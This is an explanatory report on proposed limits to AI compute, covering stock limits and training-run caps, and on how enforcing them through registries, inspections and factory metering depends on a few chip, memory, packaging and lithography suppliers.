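# How limits on AI compute depend on a concentrated chip supply chain

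## Two kinds of AI compute limit and how an AI chip is made

In AI policy, "compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from data, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments limit compute, usually because they fear that AI companies will otherwise build systems that nobody can control. Their proposals take two main forms. A stock limit restricts how many AI chips exist, or how much computing power a country, a firm or a single site may hold. A run cap limits the total calculation that a developer may use to train one model.

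Most proposals for enforcing either limit rely on a small number of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced silicon in AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing it. Three firms make the memory, Nvidia leads a small group of chip designers, and a few cloud companies own a large share of the finished chips. A government with power over these firms can monitor most AI chips as they leave the factory and stop some of them. If more firms learned to do the same work, that government could monitor and stop fewer chips.

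### What each limit measures

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include both limits in one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which makes them easy to compare. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states.

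The draft's stock limit covers chips that inspectors cannot see. Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside sites that governments have declared to the coalition's technical body. The H100 is a data-center chip from 2022, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The chips commonly come in servers of eight, so the limit allows at most two such servers outside declared sites. Each government has 120 days to submit a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its larger clusters. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips move.

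This limit applies only to unmonitored chips, since a country may own any number that inspectors can visit. Limiting the total requires a different measure, such as the production quotas proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). National authorities would license each chipmaker to make a fixed volume of high-performance chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. By limiting how many new chips are made, a quota would limit how large the world's stock could grow. Chipmakers would do the reporting, and a factory would breach the quota by making more chips than its licence allows.

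Scher and colleagues' draft caps each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs). Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP to the technical body before it starts, and include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. A developer breaches the cap when the running total passes 10²⁴ FLOP, whether that takes a little over a day on 10,000 H100s or four months on 100.

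An inspector can see that a building holds too many chips for as long as the chips stay there. A training run that exceeds a limit is harder to detect after it ends unless the chips or their operator kept a record, because the hardware looks the same as it did before.

Deciding what belongs to a run also takes more care than deciding what is a chip. Anthony Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes one of the better-known run caps, would count everything that could have changed the final model. Under the accounting rules in its *Appendixes*, a small model trained on a larger model's answers has the larger model's total added to its own, but trial models that a person reviewed and discarded do not count. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two forms of further training after the main run. They also set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further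 training of models that predate the treaty, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

A few proposals fit neither form cleanly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes "hardware caps" from "FLOP caps", which is nearly the same pair, except that its FLOP cap limits an actor's total computation in a given period. Such a cap would catch a developer who splits one large run into several small ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, instead proposes regulating how AI companies divide their compute, for instance by requiring them to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers.

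### FLOP, speed and the H100-equivalent

Total FLOP measures work done, as kilometres measure a journey. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, and it belongs to a chip or a cluster. A run cap uses the first unit and a stock limit usually the second. One formula connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This is one reason they chose 16 as the limit. A developer with a hidden cluster of the permitted size would need two years to break the run cap, so the stock limit helps enforce it. The stock limit is weaker against a developer who links several hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues count chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them carry more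 than 25 gigabits per second, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that distributed training used to need.

Chips differ in speed, so counting them is a poor measure of total computing power. The H100-equivalent expresses any chip's computing power as a number of H100s. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The number of bits is the precision, or how finely the computer records each value.

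Two totals in "H100-equivalents" may differ even when they count the same chips, because authors convert chips in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates of the world's chip stock many authors rely on, converts chips by their 8-bit speed, while others use 16-bit speed or a measure that multiplies speed by precision. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and not every chip gains as much. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and gains nothing at 8 counts as one H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed but half of one by Epoch AI's method. The same problem affects run caps. Scher and colleagues deal with it by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot halve its reported total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

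### How high the proposed limits are

The highest proposed run cap is a thousand times the lowest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the caps from four proposals, including *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training: prohibited above | Training: oversight above | Speed: prohibited above | Speed: oversight above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
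| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Al Ramiah and colleagues call 10²⁵ FLOP an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a prohibition, which makes it look stricter than it is.

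The speed limits in effect cap the stock of chips at a single site. At 16-bit precision, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is the speed of about 10,000 H100s, and 10²⁰ that of about 100,000. Aguirre describes his as a limit on how fast a running AI system may compute, but for a model in steady use, that rate is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

Run caps can also be expressed as numbers of chips. With the same assumptions as before (8-bit arithmetic, half the rated speed), a developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 130 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,300 to reach 10²⁵ and 130,000 to reach 10²⁷. At 2025 prices, 130 H100s cost about $4 million and 130,000 cost about $4 billion. A great many organisations can spend $4 million on chips, but very few can spend $4 billion, and a regulator could plausibly know all of those. Whether it is enough to watch a few large companies therefore depends largely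 on how high the cap is.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set their limit below the frontier of the day. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was higher than the compute any company had used to train a model when he wrote. *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed the lower figure, asking for a global cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which it estimated was around the size of ChatGPT.

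Governments have also used numbers like these, but to trigger duties rather than to set ceilings. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the two main examples: the EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, used both units. It required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP and on single data centers with fast internal networks and a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

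A cap at any of these levels might not slow AI for long. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* calculates what share of a catalogue of past improvements in AI algorithms would have fitted under a given cap, and concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow such improvements dramatically. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, about three times more each year by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so their draft also restricts some AI research.

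### One chip, from design to rental

Both limits ultimately concern working AI chips in data centers, and getting a chip there takes many steps. For an H100, Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software, then send the files to TSMC because Nvidia has no fab (a factory that makes chips) of its own.

In TSMC's fab, lithography machines project the circuit pattern as light onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines that only ASML sells, while coarser layers can use older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Between exposures, other machines deposit and etch thin films until the wafer holds dozens of identical logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

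Meanwhile, one of three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the logic die far faster than ordinary memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. Advanced packaging then joins the parts. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring and work as one chip.

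Epoch AI, in the notes to its *AI Chip Components* data, describes logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all in tight supply since 2023. It assumes that a chip uses its share of a logic wafer about 12 weeks before sale, and its packaging and memory about 8 weeks before. Between these steps, the logic die has been made but the AI chip is unfinished. Nvidia held some of its newer Blackwell chips in that state at the end of the third quarter of 2025. A regulator who counted only finished chips would miss them, so Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin at fabrication.

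After packaging, technicians test each chip and discard the failures. Manufacturers mount the good ones in servers with ordinary processors and networking parts. An operator installs the servers in a data center, where 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. The operator is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest data-center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle). It uses the chips for its own models or rents them to customers, who may use them remotely from another country.

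A stock limit can apply as soon as a logic die exists, but a run cap can apply only at the last step, when somebody starts a training job. A stock limit therefore depends mainly on the firms that make chips, and a run cap mainly on the firms that host them or design controls into them.

### The argument from four properties

Most of these proposals build on a case that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips are physical objects, and the paper argues that four properties make them a good means for governments to regulate AI.

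Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. It is excludable, meaning that a seller or government can keep a particular user from getting chips. It is quantifiable, so regulators can measure it and developers can report it in units that others can check. Its supply chain is also very concentrated, with a few actors dominating steps such as design, EUV lithography and fabrication. A step this concentrated is a chokepoint, meaning that whoever controls it can watch or stop what passes through.

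In their view, these properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless projects. The argument spread quickly. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) repeats the point about detectability and adds that frontier AI requires large amounts of compute. Aguirre puts the most weight on concentration, writing that verifying a legal limit would require the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies".

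Sastry and colleagues were more cautious than some later writers. One risk they list is that controls on compute give their targets a reason to evade the controls or build a separate supply chain. Enforcing controls through chokepoints could therefore weaken the chokepoints. Scher and colleagues expect the bottlenecks to loosen the longer governments wait. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

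The four properties would not all fail together. Suppose a second group of firms learned to make AI chips without ASML's machines, TSMC's packaging or the three memory makers. A large data center would still draw 10 megawatts or more, and inspectors could still measure its speed once they were inside. Excludability would suffer, because a buyer refused by one seller could go to another. Regulators could also no longer be sure they knew of every chip, including the ones in buildings too small to notice. Sastry and colleagues leave open how much a stock limit and a run cap each depend on that assurance.

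## Which firms and countries control each stage of chip production

A regulator who wants to know about every AI chip needs to know how many firms could have made one, and that number varies widely between stages of production. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, one with four equal firms scores 2,500, and US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

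| Stage or input | Leading share, 2025 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips | one firm, about 86% | none given |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | five firms, 70% | none given |
| Silicon wafers | five firms, 90% | none given |
| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan, 92% | none given |
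| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in electronics | China, 99% | 9,804 |

The gallium index uses countries' shares, while the others use firms' shares. For several stages Akimitsu had only the leading share, which is not enough to calculate an index. Many of the shares come from market researchers, who revise them every quarter, and the memory figure has already changed in 2026.

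### Design, lithography and fabrication

Newcomers have made more progress in chip design than in any other stage of production. Nvidia still dominates, but Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's shipments of Trainium2 rose from 210,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth. Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and Cambricon also design chips.

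Newer competitors have not yet reduced Nvidia's share of memory and packaging. Nvidia bought 46% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and its share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging rose from 53% to 59%. Epoch AI attributes the increase in HBM share to Nvidia's newer B300 chip, which carries 288 gigabytes of HBM compared with 80 on an H100, and to US export controls, which cut off most Chinese buyers from December 2024 and left more HBM for American buyers.

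ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, shipped 48 of them in 2025, along with 131 immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The older DUV machines matter to anyone enforcing limits on AI compute because they can still print fairly advanced chips. TrendForce (2025) says they cover the manufacturing generations labelled 45 to 7 nanometres. Below 7 nanometres, a DUV machine has to expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

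ASML also holds roughly 90% of the immersion DUV market, according to *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025). Its one established rival, Japan's Nikon, plans to give a large chipmaker a prototype of a new machine by 2027 and hopes to win customers on price. But Nikon's share has kept falling, Tom's Hardware reports, and Intel once placed 80% of Nikon's orders for this class of machine. Chinese toolmakers are improving their DUV machines but pose no near-term threat to ASML, according to TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026).

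As the only seller, ASML knows where each machine goes, but much less about what happens to it later. By Tom's Hardware's unit count, 33% of ASML's 2025 machines went to China, 25% to South Korea, 22% to Taiwan and 12% to the United States. Chinese chipmakers have reportedly upgraded some older DUV machines through the grey market. Machines are also sold second-hand, and ASML itself sold 27 used lithography systems in 2025, alongside 300 new ones (ASML, 2026).

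According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the market for chipmaking equipment, including lithography, reached $136 billion in 2025, and ASML took about a fifth of it. The rest of the top five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's production on the most advanced processes, according to Epoch AI. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC's revenue grew by 20% that quarter, but these figures cover all kinds of chips, so SMIC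 could overtake Samsung without making many AI chips.

### Memory and packaging

HBM market share is shifting among the same three companies. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% and Micron's from 21% to 18%, while Samsung's rose to 33%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The second-quarter shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,900, slightly lower than in 2025. These shifts matter little to an enforcer with access to all three firms.

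The Chinese company CXMT makes ordinary DRAM, the type of memory chip that HBM makers stack. It had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint thinks CXMT may lose more market share as its rivals ship the newest and most expensive HBM.

All three HBM makers have effectively sold their output, and the shortage should continue through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Buyers who want more therefore cannot just switch suppliers. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory fabs to start production only in 2028.

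TSMC, which makes most of the logic dies, also dominates packaging. According to analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI, its CoWoS packaging lines could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. The work then passes to less specialised companies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the finished systems.

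### Where an enforcer could count chips

An enforcer counting AI chips during production would do best to pick a stage that serves little besides AI. Epoch AI's estimates show which stages fit. Epoch used financial filings and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon made in 2025, then added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It calculated the logic wafers, packaging and HBM that those chips needed, allowing for dies and packages that fail, and divided each amount by world supply, adjusting for the manufacturing lag.

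Epoch AI also estimated world supply. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from its newest processes by the price of a wafer, then scaled up the result to account for TSMC's 90% share. For memory, it used Micron's figure of $35 billion for the 2025 HBM market, and for packaging, it used the analysts' counts of CoWoS capacity. It ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reported the middle result.

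By this method, the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The fuller version of the model, which assumes a shorter delay for logic, gives 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. The percentages are uncertain because Epoch AI infers chip numbers from revenue, but outside estimates are close. For example, TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, and Epoch AI puts it at 69%. An error of several points would still leave the designers' share of logic far below their shares of CoWoS and HBM.

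Most advanced logic goes into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined. An AI company can therefore get more logic by outbidding a phone maker, without anyone building a new factory that an inspector could notice.

No inspection is exact, and the same percentage error can hide far more AI chips at one stage of production than at another. If inspectors failed to account for 1% of the advanced logic made in 2025, they would miss about 33,000 wafers, each of which yields dozens of AI dies. Those wafers could supply about a twelfth as many AI chips as the four designers made that year. If inspectors missed 1% of the HBM, the missing memory would be enough for only about a ninetieth of the designers' output.

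Some evidence suggests that outsiders can track HBM without inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that more than a third of the world's supply went to buyers other than the four designers in the last quarter of 2024. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in that December alone. The share going to other buyers fell to 15% in the next quarter. Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones. It also already knew of the stockpiling reports, so the match is a consistency check rather than an independent discovery.

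So few firms make HBM that regional export records give a rough measure of each one's sales. Analysts at the investment bank Bernstein used public export statistics for the regions where the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix have their plants to estimate each company's HBM sales (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). For the third quarter of 2026, they estimated $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current boom.

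Counting at these stages also has weaknesses. Memory makers can move capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM, as SK Hynix did in 2026 when customer approval of its newest HBM was delayed. Inspectors would have to count finished stacks, because wafer counts wouldn't show how much HBM was made. Stacks can also be stored, so companies could use ones stockpiled before inspections began. A designer might also build an AI chip with slower memory instead of HBM.

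Packaging has more slack than it did. The four designers' share of CoWoS output fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 84% in the last, after TSMC added capacity. The remainder may be other companies' AI chips, idle lines or error in the estimate. Logic production should become a somewhat better place to count AI chips, because Nvidia is moving its next chips to the 3-nanometre process and Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced wafers.

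### Materials that China supplies

China leads at the start of the chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, 87% of its silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten. Akimitsu, using data from the US Geological Survey, classes all three as inputs to chips. China also processes about 90% of rare earths, which go into magnets for wind turbines and other power equipment.

Losing access to materials such as gallium is a greater danger to chipmakers than higher prices. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large price increase would barely change what a chip costs, but a chipmaker that could not get any might have to stop production. The Chinese government required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024, after which gallium prices outside China rose sharply.

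Akimitsu argues that China leads in gallium because it invested in processing, and that geology matters little. Gallium has no ore of its own, and refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Western plants still refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One assessment that Akimitsu cites estimated that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current output, so other countries could replace Chinese gallium, though not quickly.

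China could use these materials to disrupt chipmaking, but an enforcer could not use their movements to work out how many AI chips were made. The world produced about 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025, and even knowing where each tonne went would not be enough.

### Few firms, few countries or few governments

Calling the chip supply chain concentrated can mean that few firms do the work, that the work happens in few countries, or that few governments have legal control over it. One can be true without the others. Dozens of organisations build leading AI models, so the concentration index for developers is only around 500, but Akimitsu gets more than 5,500 after grouping them by nationality, because almost all are American or Chinese. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come from only two countries, and counting SK Hynix and Samsung together as South Korean raises the index from 3,900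 to about 7,200.

A country's role in chip production can be measured by what its firms do or by what happens on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, tracks both for 137 inputs and services. Swiss companies supply nine of these, but only one of the nine is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one, but four are produced in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Nvidia's H100 is American by headquarters, since Nvidia designs it, and Taiwanese by territory, since TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

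Liu and Turobov stress that neither link proves that a government is in control. A country with neither link can also have control. US rules closed the Chinese market for HBM in 2024, even though the largest known seller, Samsung, has its headquarters and its HBM packaging in South Korea.

Market shares are a poor guide to who has the legal control needed to enforce a limit on compute. The OECD estimates that five economies account for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors, but warns that such totals can hide much higher concentration in products with no substitute. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a commitment that the United States and eight partner countries made in December 2025 to secure the technology supply chain together. A limit on compute would need a separate agreement.

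### What concentration gives an enforcer, and what it costs

An enforcer can monitor production or block supply through the few companies that make up the supply chain. Scher and colleagues think this chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". They would start by monitoring HBM, logic dies and the later production steps, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

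The effects of a supply cutoff depend on the stage. Halting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging would stop production of new AI chips and affect little else, whereas halting TSMC's advanced logic production would also stop the supply of new phones and PCs. Cutting off sales of EUV lithography machines would take longer to have any effect, because fabs could keep using the machines they already have.

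The spread of chip design does not reduce the number of chips that inspectors can see, because when Google or Amazon designs a chip and sends it to TSMC, it becomes another customer in the same records. It does make a run cap that relies on controls built into chips more vulnerable, since every designer has to include them. A new maker of logic dies, memory or packaging also matters to an enforcer, and how much depends on its government. If Nikon won back part of the DUV market, inspectors would have a second toolmaker to watch, in a country allied with the United States. A full set of suppliers in a country outside the agreement would let buyers avoid the inspectors entirely.

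When limits on AI compute rely on a few suppliers, those suppliers and their governments can refuse to cooperate. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead their coalition, but neither is home to ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix or Samsung. An enforcer who counts chips at the packaging stage needs the consent of TSMC and Taiwan. One who counts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs the consent of three companies and, in practice, of both South Korea and the United States. Because an AI chip normally needs both packaging and HBM, an enforcer who counts at both stages could still track chips if suppliers at one stage refused. If all the important suppliers refused, the enforcer would have no alternative in the supply chain.

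ASML and its customers have reason to resist a production quota on chips, because it would make them give up much of their growth. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML's net profit rose from €2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €5 billion a year later, and that customers kept asking for more machines than it had planned to build. The company had intended to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. Suppliers also have information that regulators lack. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, for instance, so an enforcer would need a legal right to the figures or have to rely on the same analysts' estimates as Epoch AI.

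A government can also give up its leverage by changing policy. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X chips in the second quarter of 2025 after US export controls blocked their sale. By the fourth quarter, the US government had granted licences and AMD had sold part of the stock.

About 92% of leading-edge logic chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could stop the supply of most new AI chips at once. This would affect companies whether or not they had complied with a compute limit. Governments would then probably pay for replacement fabs elsewhere, and an enforcer would have to negotiate access to each new site. Chips already in data centers outside the war zone would keep running in the meantime.

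## How a limit on chip stocks is enforced through chipmakers

To enforce a stock limit, inspectors have to keep an inventory of the world's AI chips, and chipmakers hold most of the records needed for it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets rules for this inventory, covering existing chips in Article V and new ones in Article VI. A technical body would carry out both articles under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

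### Declaring the chips that already exist

The process starts with declarations from the chips' owners. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so honest declarations from them would cover most of it. Smaller clusters take longer to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

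Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records from the previous few years. They would need the books of chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and also of server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker instead of the company that will use the chips. According to Epoch AI, customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year, yet Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data-center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe. If the server makers refused to share their records, inspectors would lose track of many chips at the assembly plant.

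Sales records could also reveal a government's secret project. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified program probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point.

### Metering new production

Under Article VI, the count of new chips would start in the factory. The technical body would monitor every production step, from HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines, so that nobody could secretly set up a second supply chain. Inspectors would track each new AI chip until an operator installed it in a declared cluster.

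The draft leaves the methods to a future annex, but earlier papers suggest some. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical regime based on nuclear inspections. Fabs would report their stocks of AI chips and chipmaking machines, inspectors would watch the gates continuously, and instruments on the production line would record output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could take sample chips midway through production to check them against an agreed design.

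Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor a former missile plant without going inside, by weighing, and sometimes X-raying, any vehicle leaving it that was big enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at a chip plant would have to go inside, because a truck full of AI chips looks much like a truck full of phone chips. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors inside the plant could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI.

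TSMC's cooperation matters most, because it makes most of the logic dies and packages them. If TSMC didn't cooperate, inspectors could still count HBM at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but they would not learn which chips the memory went into or who bought them. Inspectors also need the memory makers' cooperation, because otherwise they would have to trust TSMC's own figures. Taiwan's disputed status makes access to TSMC harder to arrange. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites, under a three-way agreement with the United States.

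Article VI also lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, while leaving enough production to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. This optional clause is the only part of the draft that would cap the world's total stock, and the United States and China would both have to agree to use it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six track production, but only two cap it.

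### Registering, moving and scrapping chips

A registry records the owner and address of each chip in the count. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could set one up in less than a year. Data-center operators would register their chips and update the entries after every sale. Inspectors would then visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips is there.

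Inspectors can detect a large theft by checking a modest random sample of chips. If a site has lost 1% of its chips, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, but if it has lost 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. This assumes that nobody can forge a chip's identity. The H100 has a secret key that could identify it, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key is safe from a determined government. Anyone who extracted it could pass off another chip as the registered one. The registry therefore depends on Nvidia and the other designers to build in identifiers that are hard to copy.

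The draft treaty's registry would also deliberately leave out some chips. Governments would have to register only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone combines loose chips into a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but decided against it because they expected few loose chips to remain once the clusters were registered.

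Chips are easiest to lose in transit. Under Article V, the technical body must approve each transfer in advance, and for international shipments both governments must coordinate with it on the route, custody and receipt. This depends on honest reports from server makers, distributors and cloud providers. If one of them gave a false destination, inspectors might not notice until the chips failed to arrive. Epoch AI thinks most of the chips smuggled into China went through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia.

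The draft has stricter rules for chipmaking machines than for chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but the United States and China would both have to agree to each sale of machines. The technical body would normally refuse sales of either to non-members. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can make them for many years. They worry that a country could join the treaty, build its own supply chain and then withdraw.

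Preventing a country from building its own chip supply chain would take the cooperation of ASML and the other toolmakers, along with the Dutch, American and Japanese governments. Their cooperation would be less effective against a country that already had much of a supply chain when it joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips.

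Scrapped chips leave the inventory, so an owner could hide a working chip by falsely reporting it as scrapped. Article V therefore counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and its owner may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. Governments could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Verifying destruction depends on the owners, above all the hyperscalers, and could become a large job. If chips lasted five years and the stock levelled off at 20 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to witness the destruction of about 4 million a year.

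### Halting factories that inspectors cannot track

Under Article VI, a factory that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts its monitoring. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete halt is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers.

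Satellites can show that a fab has closed, but a fab that stops making AI chips and keeps making other chips looks as busy as before. Inspectors would need access to the fab to tell the difference, and the fallback is for places where they don't have it. In those places, a government would have to close the whole fab or cut off AI chips at the packaging or HBM stage.

The fallback is weakest against the two countries in charge, China and the United States, because each could veto a decision by the technical body that inspectors could not track one of its fabs.

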